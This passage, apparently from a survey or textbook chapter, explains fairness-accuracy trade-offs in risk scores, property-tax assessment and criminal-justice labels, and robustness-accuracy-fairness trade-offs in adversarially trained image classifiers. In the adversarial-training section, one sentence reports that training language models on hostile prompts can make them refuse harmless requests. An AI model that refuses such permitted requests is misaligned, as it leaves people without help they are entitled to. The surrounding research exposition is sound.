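Lecture notes for *CS 294*, a course on fairness in machine learning, point out an exception for systems that never flag anyone wrongly. Such a system has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. But if it misses 30% of actual positives, the groups still differ among the people it doesn't flag, of whom 23% are actual positives in the first group and 7% in the second.

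Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, about 30% are actual positives, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
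- Balance for the negative class: actual negatives have the same average score in both groups.

Three fairness conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for actual positives across groups, and equal average scores for actual negatives across groups. All three can hold together only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A calibrated group's average score equals its base rate p. If actual positives average y and actual negatives average x, then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). Two different base rates can satisfy this with the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, so that every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of producing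 the scores, including human judgment.

Better predictions make the conflict smaller, so neither result implies that accuracy works against fairness. If PPV in the table rose from 70% to 95% and the false negative rate stayed the same, the false positive rates would be 3.7% and 0.9%, and the gap between them would shrink from 22.5 points to less than 3.

### The accuracy-fairness frontier

A fairness constraint removes some decision rules from consideration and adds none. The most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint can therefore be as accurate as the best of all possible rules, but not more accurate, as long as the data, the features and the measure of accuracy stay the same.

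Requiring a system to select the same share of each group can lower its accuracy, by an amount that depends on which people get a different decision. Imagine a clinic that screens 1,000 people in each of two groups, using features that can only separate people with an 80% chance of having a disease from people with a 20% chance. Group A has 500 high-chance people and group B has 200. If the clinic flags only the high-chance people, it is right 80% of the time in both groups, but it flags 50% of A and 20% of B. To equalize these rates, it has to change 300 decisions, and each change lowers the chance of being right from 80% to 20%. That adds 180 mistakes on average, so overall accuracy falls from 80% to 71%.

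Accuracy would fall less if many people were close to the borderline. Flagging someone with a 45% chance of disease, instead of clearing them, reduces the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.1. For someone with a 5% chance, the reduction is 0.9. The first steps toward equal selection rates can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even when the last steps reduce it a lot.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the definition of fairness. In this example 50% of group A and 32% of group B have the disease, so even a perfect classifier would have an 18-point gap in selection rates, and closing that gap would lower accuracy by 9 points. The same classifier would have no gap in error rates. As prediction improves, the accuracy lost by equalizing error rates therefore falls to zero, while equalizing selection rates still reduces accuracy.

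Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, proved that for yes-or-no decisions in general, every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to each person's estimated probability, with a separate cut-off for each group. The idea behind the proof is that any other rule can be improved by swapping decisions within a group. For example, if a rule rejects someone with a 60% chance of success and accepts someone from the same group with a 40% chance, swapping the two decisions makes the rule more accurate without changing the group's selection rate. The result covers partial as well as full equality, and it holds whether the developer adjusts the data, the training or the finished model's outputs.

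Some of these rules are hard to defend. When a decision helps some people and harms others, a rule on the frontier may select people *below* the cut-off. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy, and they measure fairness as the difference in average benefit between groups. In their simulation, the most efficient way to shrink a small remaining gap was to treat everyone in one group except those with the highest probabilities. This lowers the better-off group's average benefit by withholding treatment from the people most likely to need it. The problem doesn't arise when fairness is measured by selection rate, because the best rules then always favor higher probabilities.

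An evaluator can judge an existing system by how far it falls short of the frontier. To find the frontier, the evaluator tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps those that no other pair beats on both criteria. This requires only the distribution of probabilities within each group, which is easier to estimate than an accurate prediction for each person. Wilms and Heitz found the frontier for census data on income, using 100 cut-offs per group, and it beat an earlier method that built fairness into training. That method had no access to the sensitive attribute, but it had learned to treat the groups as if they had different cut-offs, apparently by relying on features correlated with the attribute.

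The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, which constrains two error rates. It also assumes that the developer may set a different cut-off for each group. US lenders generally have to use one model for everyone. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) studied how well a developer can estimate the frontier under that restriction. They defined fairness as equal prediction error in two groups and worked mainly with linear models.

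Their limit on the estimation error depends on the sum of 1/√n for the two groups, where n is the number of people sampled from each. With 10,000 people from one group and 400 from the other, the sum is 0.060. Doubling the larger sample lowers it only to 0.057, while adding 400 people to the smaller one lowers it to 0.045. But a developer who already knows how the features are distributed, perhaps from loan applications, should collect more outcomes from the group that has more weight in the objective or more varied features. If the developer doesn't know this and different features predict the outcome in each group, more even samples work better.

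Fallah and colleagues also found that limited data can raise one group's prediction error while lowering the other's, so the finished model may strike a different balance between the groups from the one the developer chose. Their experiments used only simulated data, but a developer should still check each group's error on new cases instead of assuming that training produced the intended balance.

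### Gains on both criteria in property taxes

Many systems in use have weak models or lack useful features, so they are well below the frontier, as the risk assessment tool in Catalan prisons was. Such systems can become fairer and more accurate at the same time. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in US property taxation, using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of 3,007 counties (95%).

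Counties estimate the market value of each home and tax it in proportion. If a county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $1 million home at $900,000, a 1% tax takes 1.2% of the cheaper home's price and 0.9% of the expensive one's. A tax that falls more heavily on cheaper homes is regressive, and Smith and colleagues treat regressivity as unfairness. It is often unintentional. Assessors know less about a home than its buyer does, so their estimates tend toward the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones.

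The study measured accuracy against sale prices and used three measures of regressivity. The table applies them to the two homes in the example.

| Measure | What it calculates | Value for exact assessments | Value for the two homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | Average error as a share of the sale price | 0% | 15% |
| Price-related differential | Average ratio of assessed value to price, divided by total assessed value over total price | 1 | 1.13 (above 1.03 is regressive) |
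| Log coefficient | How the logarithm of that ratio changes with the logarithm of the price | 0 | −0.12 (negative is regressive) |
| Suits Index | Whether cheaper homes' share of total assessed value exceeds their share of total price | 0 | −0.03 (negative is regressive) |

Smith and colleagues first compared the counties' existing assessments. About 98% were regressive according to the log coefficient, and counties with smaller errors tended to be less regressive. That is only a correlation, so they also built their own models for each county, trained them on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year.

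One experiment compared a model that used three property characteristics, such as building size and construction quality, with one that added up to twelve more. The other experiment started from the county's own assessments and added public census data about the neighborhood, including income and education but not race. It left out 17 states that cap annual increases in assessed value. The next table shows how many counties had statistically significant changes in both accuracy and fairness.

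| Information added | Counties tested | Both changed significantly | Both improved | One improved and the other worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property characteristics | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

Trade-offs and clear gains from the census data were both rare. Of the 1,619 counties, 1,381 showed no significant change on both criteria. The census experiment is still the more informative of the two because it started from assessments that counties use, while the other started from a three-characteristic model so simple that almost any addition could have improved it.

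The study also identifies when a trade-off would appear. Suppose models A and B predict the logarithm of the price and have the same average prediction. The log coefficient then changes by

½ × [(variance of B's predictions − variance of A's) + (A's mean squared error − B's)] / variance of log prices.

If B is more accurate, the second difference is positive. Fairness can then get worse only if the variance of the predictions falls by more than the mean squared error does. For example, let the variance of log prices be 0.25 and let the error fall from 0.10 to 0.08. If the variance of the predictions rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the log coefficient improves from −0.30 to −0.22. If it falls from 0.20 to 0.17, the coefficient worsens to −0.32, even though the model is more accurate. Accuracy and fairness mostly improved together because new information about homes usually spreads predictions out,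 by letting the model tell cheap homes from expensive ones.

Property tax appeals can improve accuracy while reducing fairness. When owners of overvalued expensive homes win appeals, their assessments become more accurate, but the tax burden shifts toward cheaper homes. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by sale price appealed four times as often as owners of homes in the bottom fifth between 2021 and 2023.

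The property tax results don't hold for every definition of fairness, because an exact assessment is perfectly fair on the measures used there, while a perfect classifier can still select groups at different rates. Smith and colleagues also caution that counties already close to the frontier may face more trade-offs.

### How large the cost has been elsewhere

Some earlier evidence that fairness can be improved with little loss of accuracy came from public services that can help only a limited number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four: mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, housing inspections, support for students likely to drop out, and help for school fundraising projects. They measured accuracy as the share of selected cases that were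 actual positives, and fairness as the ratio between groups in the share of actual positives selected. Before any correction, the share of actual positives selected was 50% higher for white people in the jail program, and the disparity in the dropout program reached 250%.

Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen on earlier data, and tested the result on later cases. The disparities shrank considerably, and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

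Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the limited number of places helps to explain this. A program with 500 places selects people near the top of the ranking, where those just above and just below the cut-off are similarly likely to need help. If it replaces 40 people who each have a 55% chance of needing help with 40 who have a 50% chance, it reaches two fewer people in need on average, which lowers the share of selected people who need help by 0.4 percentage points. They expect larger losses in accuracy when a program selects many more people or when the features are much less predictive for one group.

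Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that one correction method lowered accuracy by about 1 to 16 percentage points on data from criminal justice, income, health care, education and other areas. The loss was small for the COMPAS data and for a large set of income records. Elsewhere, part of the loss came from a change of objective rather than from the fairness constraint. The method chose cut-offs to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among actual positives and among actual negatives. When the outcome is rare, maximizing balanced accuracy leads to many more flags and lowers ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint. A test that isolates the constraint's effect would compare two sets of cut-offs with the same objective, one with the constraint and one without.

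A correction can also reduce accuracy without improving fairness. Narla's correction narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap was above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it was below 5 points. Some of these gaps may have been noise, and correcting noise reduces accuracy for no benefit. All five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded tiny groups or chose the cut-offs on data not used to train the model.

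The largest reported loss of accuracy is in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), who trained a series of models on the COMPAS data, from one that maximized accuracy to one with almost equal selection rates. From the first model to the last, measured accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else. These figures are hard to compare with Narla's small loss on COMPAS, partly because the article defines the outcome as a high or low COMPAS score in one place and discusses it as rearrest in others. A better method might also have lost less accuracy at the same level of fairness.

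### When the labels are biased

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not regard their result as evidence that fairness reduces accuracy because, they argue, the labels are biased. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only who was arrested. If police arrest people in one group more readily, a model that predicts arrests well will reproduce that difference and score well on accuracy for doing so.

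An example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 40% in group B. The records then show 240 reoffenders in A and 120 in B. The table compares a model that perfectly predicts reoffending with one that perfectly predicts arrest.

| | Predicts reoffending | Predicts arrest |
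|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the records | 88% | 100% |
| Actual accuracy | 100% | 88% |
| Gap in selection rates | 0 points | 12 points |

The fairer model, which has equal selection rates, is 12 points more accurate, but an evaluator who had only the arrest records would conclude that it is 12 points less accurate.

The example assumes that the two groups reoffend at the same rate, which arrest records cannot confirm. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data on who commits crimes doesn't exist. The measured loss of accuracy may therefore not be real, but nobody can show from these records that equal selection rates would improve accuracy. If the true reoffending rates differed, equalizing selection rates could still reduce accuracy.

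Biased labels can also distort fairness scores. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes tests of models that mark regions of an image. The experimenters deliberately corrupted some labels and kept the correct ones for comparison. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% on a set of face photographs, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones. A developer who relied on the corrupted labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

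Collecting more data with the same faulty labels is unlikely to help. In experiments for *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. The models then missed more of that group's actual positives, and the changed labels affected fairness considerably more than having fewer people from the group in the data did.

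Whether biased labels overturn a result depends on the direction of the bias. Smith and colleagues used sale prices as the true values of homes, but they cite research that found homes in majority-Black neighborhoods valued up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. Their models learn those lower prices. Still, many of these homes are currently assessed above their sale prices, so more accurate assessments would lower their owners' taxes and make the tax fairer, even though the prices reflect discrimination.

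When better labels are unavailable, an evaluator can calculate how biased the existing ones would have to be to change the conclusion. In the arrest example, the recorded rates are 24% in group A and 12% in group B. If police arrest 80% of reoffenders in group A, the true rates are equal only if they arrest 40% in group B. If they arrest 60% in group B, the true rates are 30% and 20%, and a perfect predictor of reoffending would have a 10-point gap in selection rates. Closing that gap would reduce actual accuracy by 5 points.

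## Robustness against accuracy and against fairness

Training a classifier to withstand deliberate attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the loss is far larger for some kinds of input than for others. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because an attack on an image is easy to define. The attacker may change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount. Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the data or from current training methods.

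### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on a set of examples. In adversarial training, the program first searches for the small change to each example that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the altered example correctly. It repeats both steps throughout training because each adjustment changes which alterations increase the error most. Developers of language models do something similar when they train on hostile prompts, which can make the models refuse harmless requests.

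Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, cars and ships. The standard attack can change each color value in an image by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Evaluators report accuracy on the unaltered images and robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within that limit. Attack programs can't try every change, so measured robust accuracy may be higher than the true value.

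*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training produced 93.8% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produced 83.5% accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy.

The better choice depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the adversarially trained network does better only when more than 19% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 2%.

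### When the conflict is mathematical

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each case belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the class with probability p, for example 95%. Each weak feature is a noisy number whose average is slightly above zero in one class and slightly below zero in the other.

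A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but many of them together predict it well. Suppose there are 10,000, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class. Their average falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses only the weak features is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the weak features' average from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then point to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same change is far too small to flip the reliable feature from +1 to −1.

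Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − d on this task has a robust accuracy of at most pd/(1 − p) against such an attacker. To see why, take 1,000 cases with p = 0.95. The reliable feature matches the class in 950 cases and contradicts it in 50. The attack reverses the weak features of the 950 matching cases, which makes them indistinguishable from unattacked contradictory cases of the opposite class. The classifier therefore gets an attacked case right only if it would misclassify an unattacked case with the same features.

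A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Its robust accuracy is highest if all 10 fall among the 50 contradictory cases, an error rate of 20% on those cases. It then classifies 20% of the 950 attacked cases correctly, or 190, and none of the remaining 50, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

| Accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
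| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves the results in the last row. More data cannot remove this conflict, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of how the features behave. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a common type of linear classifier, ordinary training leads to more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training leads to 95% on both.

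A similar pattern appeared in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, while a robust one ignored them. As ordinary training included pixels with weaker links to the digit, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to the curve it fitted to one type of attack, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cut the size of the change needed by about two thirds. The paper's explanation is that a classifier sensitive enough to tell similar dog breeds apart also responds to smaller alterations.

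### Whether real images force the conflict

Yang and colleagues replied that the two classes overlap in the artificial task but not in real image collections. In four image datasets, they measured the distance between the closest images from different classes, using the largest difference in any one color value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Largest change the attacker may make | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
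|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the attacker's limit. An altered CIFAR-10 training image is at most 0.031 from its original and at least 0.181 from every training image of another class, so a rule that compared these distances would still classify it correctly. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands any change of up to r.

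This proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that a training program can find it. New images make this difficult, because a new photograph of a cat may be far from every known dog and still be farther from every known cat. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in each dataset, and other images of different classes could lie closer together. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that even where a perfect classifier exists, today's models may rely on fragile features for their accuracy.

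Pixel distance is also an imperfect guide to what an image shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people misclassified many of the altered CIFAR-10 images that its best model got wrong. Some attacks within the standard limit therefore damage the information needed to classify the image, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target for that test.

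The evidence against current training methods is that their results generalize poorly to new images. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones, a drop of 16 points, compared with 6 points after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy dropped by 50 points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

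The theorem therefore proves that a conflict can be unavoidable, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for ordinary photographs. Developers choosing a model today still face the loss that existing methods cause.

### The size of the loss in current models

Papers on robust models usually report the models' accuracy but not that of a comparable ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attacks. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024. The last column below shows how much less accurate the robust models were, on average, than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

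| Test | Robust models | Average accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each color value may change by 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

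About half of these comparisons use a substitute for the ordinary model because no one had published the accuracy of one with exactly the same architecture. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Some of the robust models also had extra training data, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points.

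The best robust models lose less accuracy than average. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary model is 5.9 points more accurate. If the ordinary model fails under every attack and all mistakes are equally bad, the robust one is the better choice once about 7% of inputs are attacks, compared with 19% for the networks from 2020.

Progress has taken a lot of computing power, though. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) notes that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 44% to 71% in six years. It also reports that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training, and that some of the leading techniques are hard to reproduce exactly.

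Training against stronger attacks can also reduce accuracy much more than it improves robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that a small network trained with one method had 82.1% accuracy and 50.7% robust accuracy. When the same method was used with larger alterations, accuracy fell by 4.5 points and robust accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

### Which classes lose most

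An average loss can hide large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The table shows the two hardest and two easiest classes. After ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero for all four.

| Class | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
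|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 23.5 points on cats but only 2.9 on ships. It also protected cats the least against attack. It widened the accuracy gap between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 points, and under attack the gap was 48.4 points.

These categories are objects, but the same subtraction gives a fairness gap when the categories are groups of people. Xu and colleagues warn that a face recognition system could protect some ethnic communities less well than others. An attacker can also target the weakest class. A driving system with good average robustness is still dangerous if its weakest class is pedestrians.

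Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found gaps between classes across several datasets and network architectures. They attribute the gaps mainly to the data, in which some classes, such as cats and dogs, look alike, because the same classes tended to be weak whatever the architecture or training settings. Adversarial training usually widened a gap that ordinary training had already produced.

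A simple example shows why the harder class loses most. Suppose a classifier uses one measurement to separate two equally common classes. The measurement averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in the compact class, and 3 with a standard deviation of 2 in the spread-out class. The classifier assigns everything above a chosen boundary to the spread-out class, and an attacker can move any measurement by 0.5. Xu and colleagues analyzed a model of this kind, and so did Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022). The boundaries below come from formulas in the second paper, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*.

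| Aim | Boundary | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 26.8% |
| Highest accuracy | 1.42 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% | 23.7% |
| Highest robust accuracy | 1.74 | 4.1% | 26.4% | 15.3% | 23.0% |

The attack can cause errors on cases within 0.5 of the boundary. The compact class has more cases in that strip than the spread-out class does, so moving the boundary away from the compact class protects more cases than it exposes. The move also increases errors in the spread-out class, which already had more of them.

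Average error rises by less than one point between the second and third rows, but the gap between the classes grows from about 14 to about 22 points. Lower average accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the unequal treatment. On CIFAR-10, accuracy became more unequal across classes and also fell somewhat even for the easiest ones.

Accuracy on rare classes can fall for a different reason. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied two classes with the same spread but different frequencies in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*. In one of their examples, the majority class is 7.4 times as common as the minority class, and the classifier can use 4 strong features and 48 weak ones. The most accurate classifier has an error rate below 0.1% in both classes.

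The most robust classifier ignores the weak features, because the attacker can reverse them, and treats the strong ones as less informative. With less evidence, it relies more on one class being much more common. Its error rate rises to 50% in the minority class but stays below 0.1% in the majority class. Overall accuracy is still about 94%, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss the failure.

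### Gaps and minimum protection in newer evaluations

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measured class-level robustness in 22 existing models without attacking them. For each image, the method subtracts the model's confidence in the strongest alternative class from its confidence in the correct one. It uses the difference to calculate a minimum size for any change to the image that could alter the model's answer. Averaging these minimums within each class gives a separate robustness score for each one, such as cats or cars.

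Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. Models with higher average scores also had larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a conflict between robustness and fairness. Their detailed results for two of the models support a less pessimistic reading.

| Measure | Model with a low score | Model with a high score |
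|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on RobustBench | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| Average robustness score | 0.105 | 0.465 |
| Gap between strongest and weakest class | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Gini coefficient (0 means all classes are equal) | 0.194 | 0.135 |
| Score of the weakest class | 0.047 | 0.283 |

The gap is three times as large in the second model, but its weakest class scores six times as high as the first model's weakest, and higher than the first model's strongest (0.158). The second model also has a lower Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would prefer the first model, even though every class scores lower in it.

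Part of the apparent conflict may come from the scale of the score. If one model is more confident than another, its class scores are higher and the gap between them is wider. The scores in the table don't correct for this. Before correction, this method's ranking of the CIFAR-10 models had a correlation of only 0.66 with their ranking under real attacks. After Shah and colleagues adjusted the confidence scale, the correlation was 0.87.

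The weakest class still needs its own minimum robustness score. Two of the five ImageNet models had positive average scores but at least one class that scored 0.000. For such a class, the average guarantees no robustness. The zero doesn't prove that an attack on every image in the class would succeed, because the method gives only a lower limit on robustness.

### When fairness weakens robustness

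Improving fairness can also reduce robustness. In the example with two classes, making the error rates equal moves the boundary from 1.42 to 1.00, into the more crowded part of the compact class. More cases then lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across, and average error under an attack of the same strength rises from 23.7% to 26.8%.

Tran and colleagues proved that in this model the boundary that equalizes error rates also minimizes the average distance between cases and the boundary. A weaker fairness requirement moves the boundary a shorter distance in the same direction. The effect also depends on how fairness is defined. Equalizing the error rates *under attack* would put the boundary at 1.17 and give an average error under attack of 25.2%, better than 26.8% but worse than with no fairness requirement.

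They tested the idea on neural networks that classified faces by ethnicity or age, and on two sets of object images. During training, they added a penalty for differences between groups in average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. As the penalty grew, the gaps between groups shrank, but ordinary errors increased and cases moved closer to the decision boundary. On the ethnicity task, the share of cases that the model classified correctly but an attacker could make it misclassify was up to 9% larger than without the penalty.

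The effect depends on how the groups differ. If both classes in the example had the same spread, a single boundary would equalize the error rates and minimize errors with and without an attack, so there would be no conflict. The proof covers only one boundary between two simple classes, and the experiments cover a few image tasks, so neither shows that every fairness correction weakens a system. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites related findings that giving underrepresented groups more influence in training can make them easier to attack. Because the review deliberately focuses on harmful interactions, it can't show how common they are.

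### Fairness at a new site

Robustness also includes performance on new data when nobody is attacking. For a fair system, the question is whether it stays fair after such a distribution shift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, investigated this with chest X-rays. (This is a different group from the one that measured distances between images.)

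They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston dataset. The models covered every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, twelve settings and three random starting points. They then tested the models on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They compared the patient groups by how often the models missed a disease or, for the label "no finding", wrongly declared an ill patient healthy.

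In Boston, ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. Several correction methods reduced these gaps with little loss of overall performance. The study measured overall performance as the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

Models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but their fairness in Boston was a much weaker guide to their fairness elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the outside data. In another three, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness on the outside data was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for lung effusion by age, to −0.50, for collapsed lung by sex and race. Only one of the five outside datasets recorded race, so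 the results on race compare Boston with that dataset alone.

The researchers trained one model on the California data to recognize X-rays with no finding. On that data, it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. On the Boston data, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. A hospital that monitored only the overall error rate would notice that the model had become worse, but not that the rate had risen much more for women.

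The gap at a new site equals the old gap plus the difference between the groups' changes in error rate. A correction at the first site reduces only the old gap. Patients and disease rates can differ between sites. In this study, 40% of the Boston images had no finding, compared with 10% of the California images. The researchers also chose a new cut-off for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the original one could see different gaps.

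A later review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers accuracy at new sites but not fairness. It reports that models lost up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients they detect, stayed above 85% in most outside tests. These losses are compatible with the strong correlations in the X-ray study, because models can keep their ranking even if they all get worse. A hospital therefore needs local data on accuracy and on error rates for each patient group before it relies on results from elsewhere.

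### Remedies that improved two criteria at once

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered when training carries over better to new images. In 2020 experiments, Yang and colleagues combined dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes the model when a small alteration to the input changes its output. On the house-number images, adding dropout raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a stronger penalty, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.7% and robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. The benefit depended on the training method, since dropout with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

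Adversarial training can improve accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on small samples of handwritten digits, where the altered examples served as extra training data. As the training set grew, the benefit disappeared, and adversarial training then reduced accuracy.

Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can also reduce the loss of accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, a system of this kind lost the least accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 systems, but it was still 4.3 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

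Xu and colleagues developed a method to reduce the gaps between classes. During training, it checks each class on separate images. If a class has too many ordinary errors, it gives those errors more weight. If too many of the class's images are easy to push across the boundary, it trains that class against larger alterations. Both steps are necessary because giving more weight to vulnerable images in one class made them harder to attack but increased the class's ordinary errors. The table compares the combined method with plain adversarial training.

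| Dataset and method | Average accuracy | Accuracy, worst class | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| House numbers, plain | 90.6% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| House numbers, combined | 92.3% | 87.2% | 56.1% | 36.0% |

On the house numbers, all four figures improved, so the plain models were below the Pareto frontier. On CIFAR-10, robustness and the results for the worst class improved, but average accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so the developer had to accept a trade-off.

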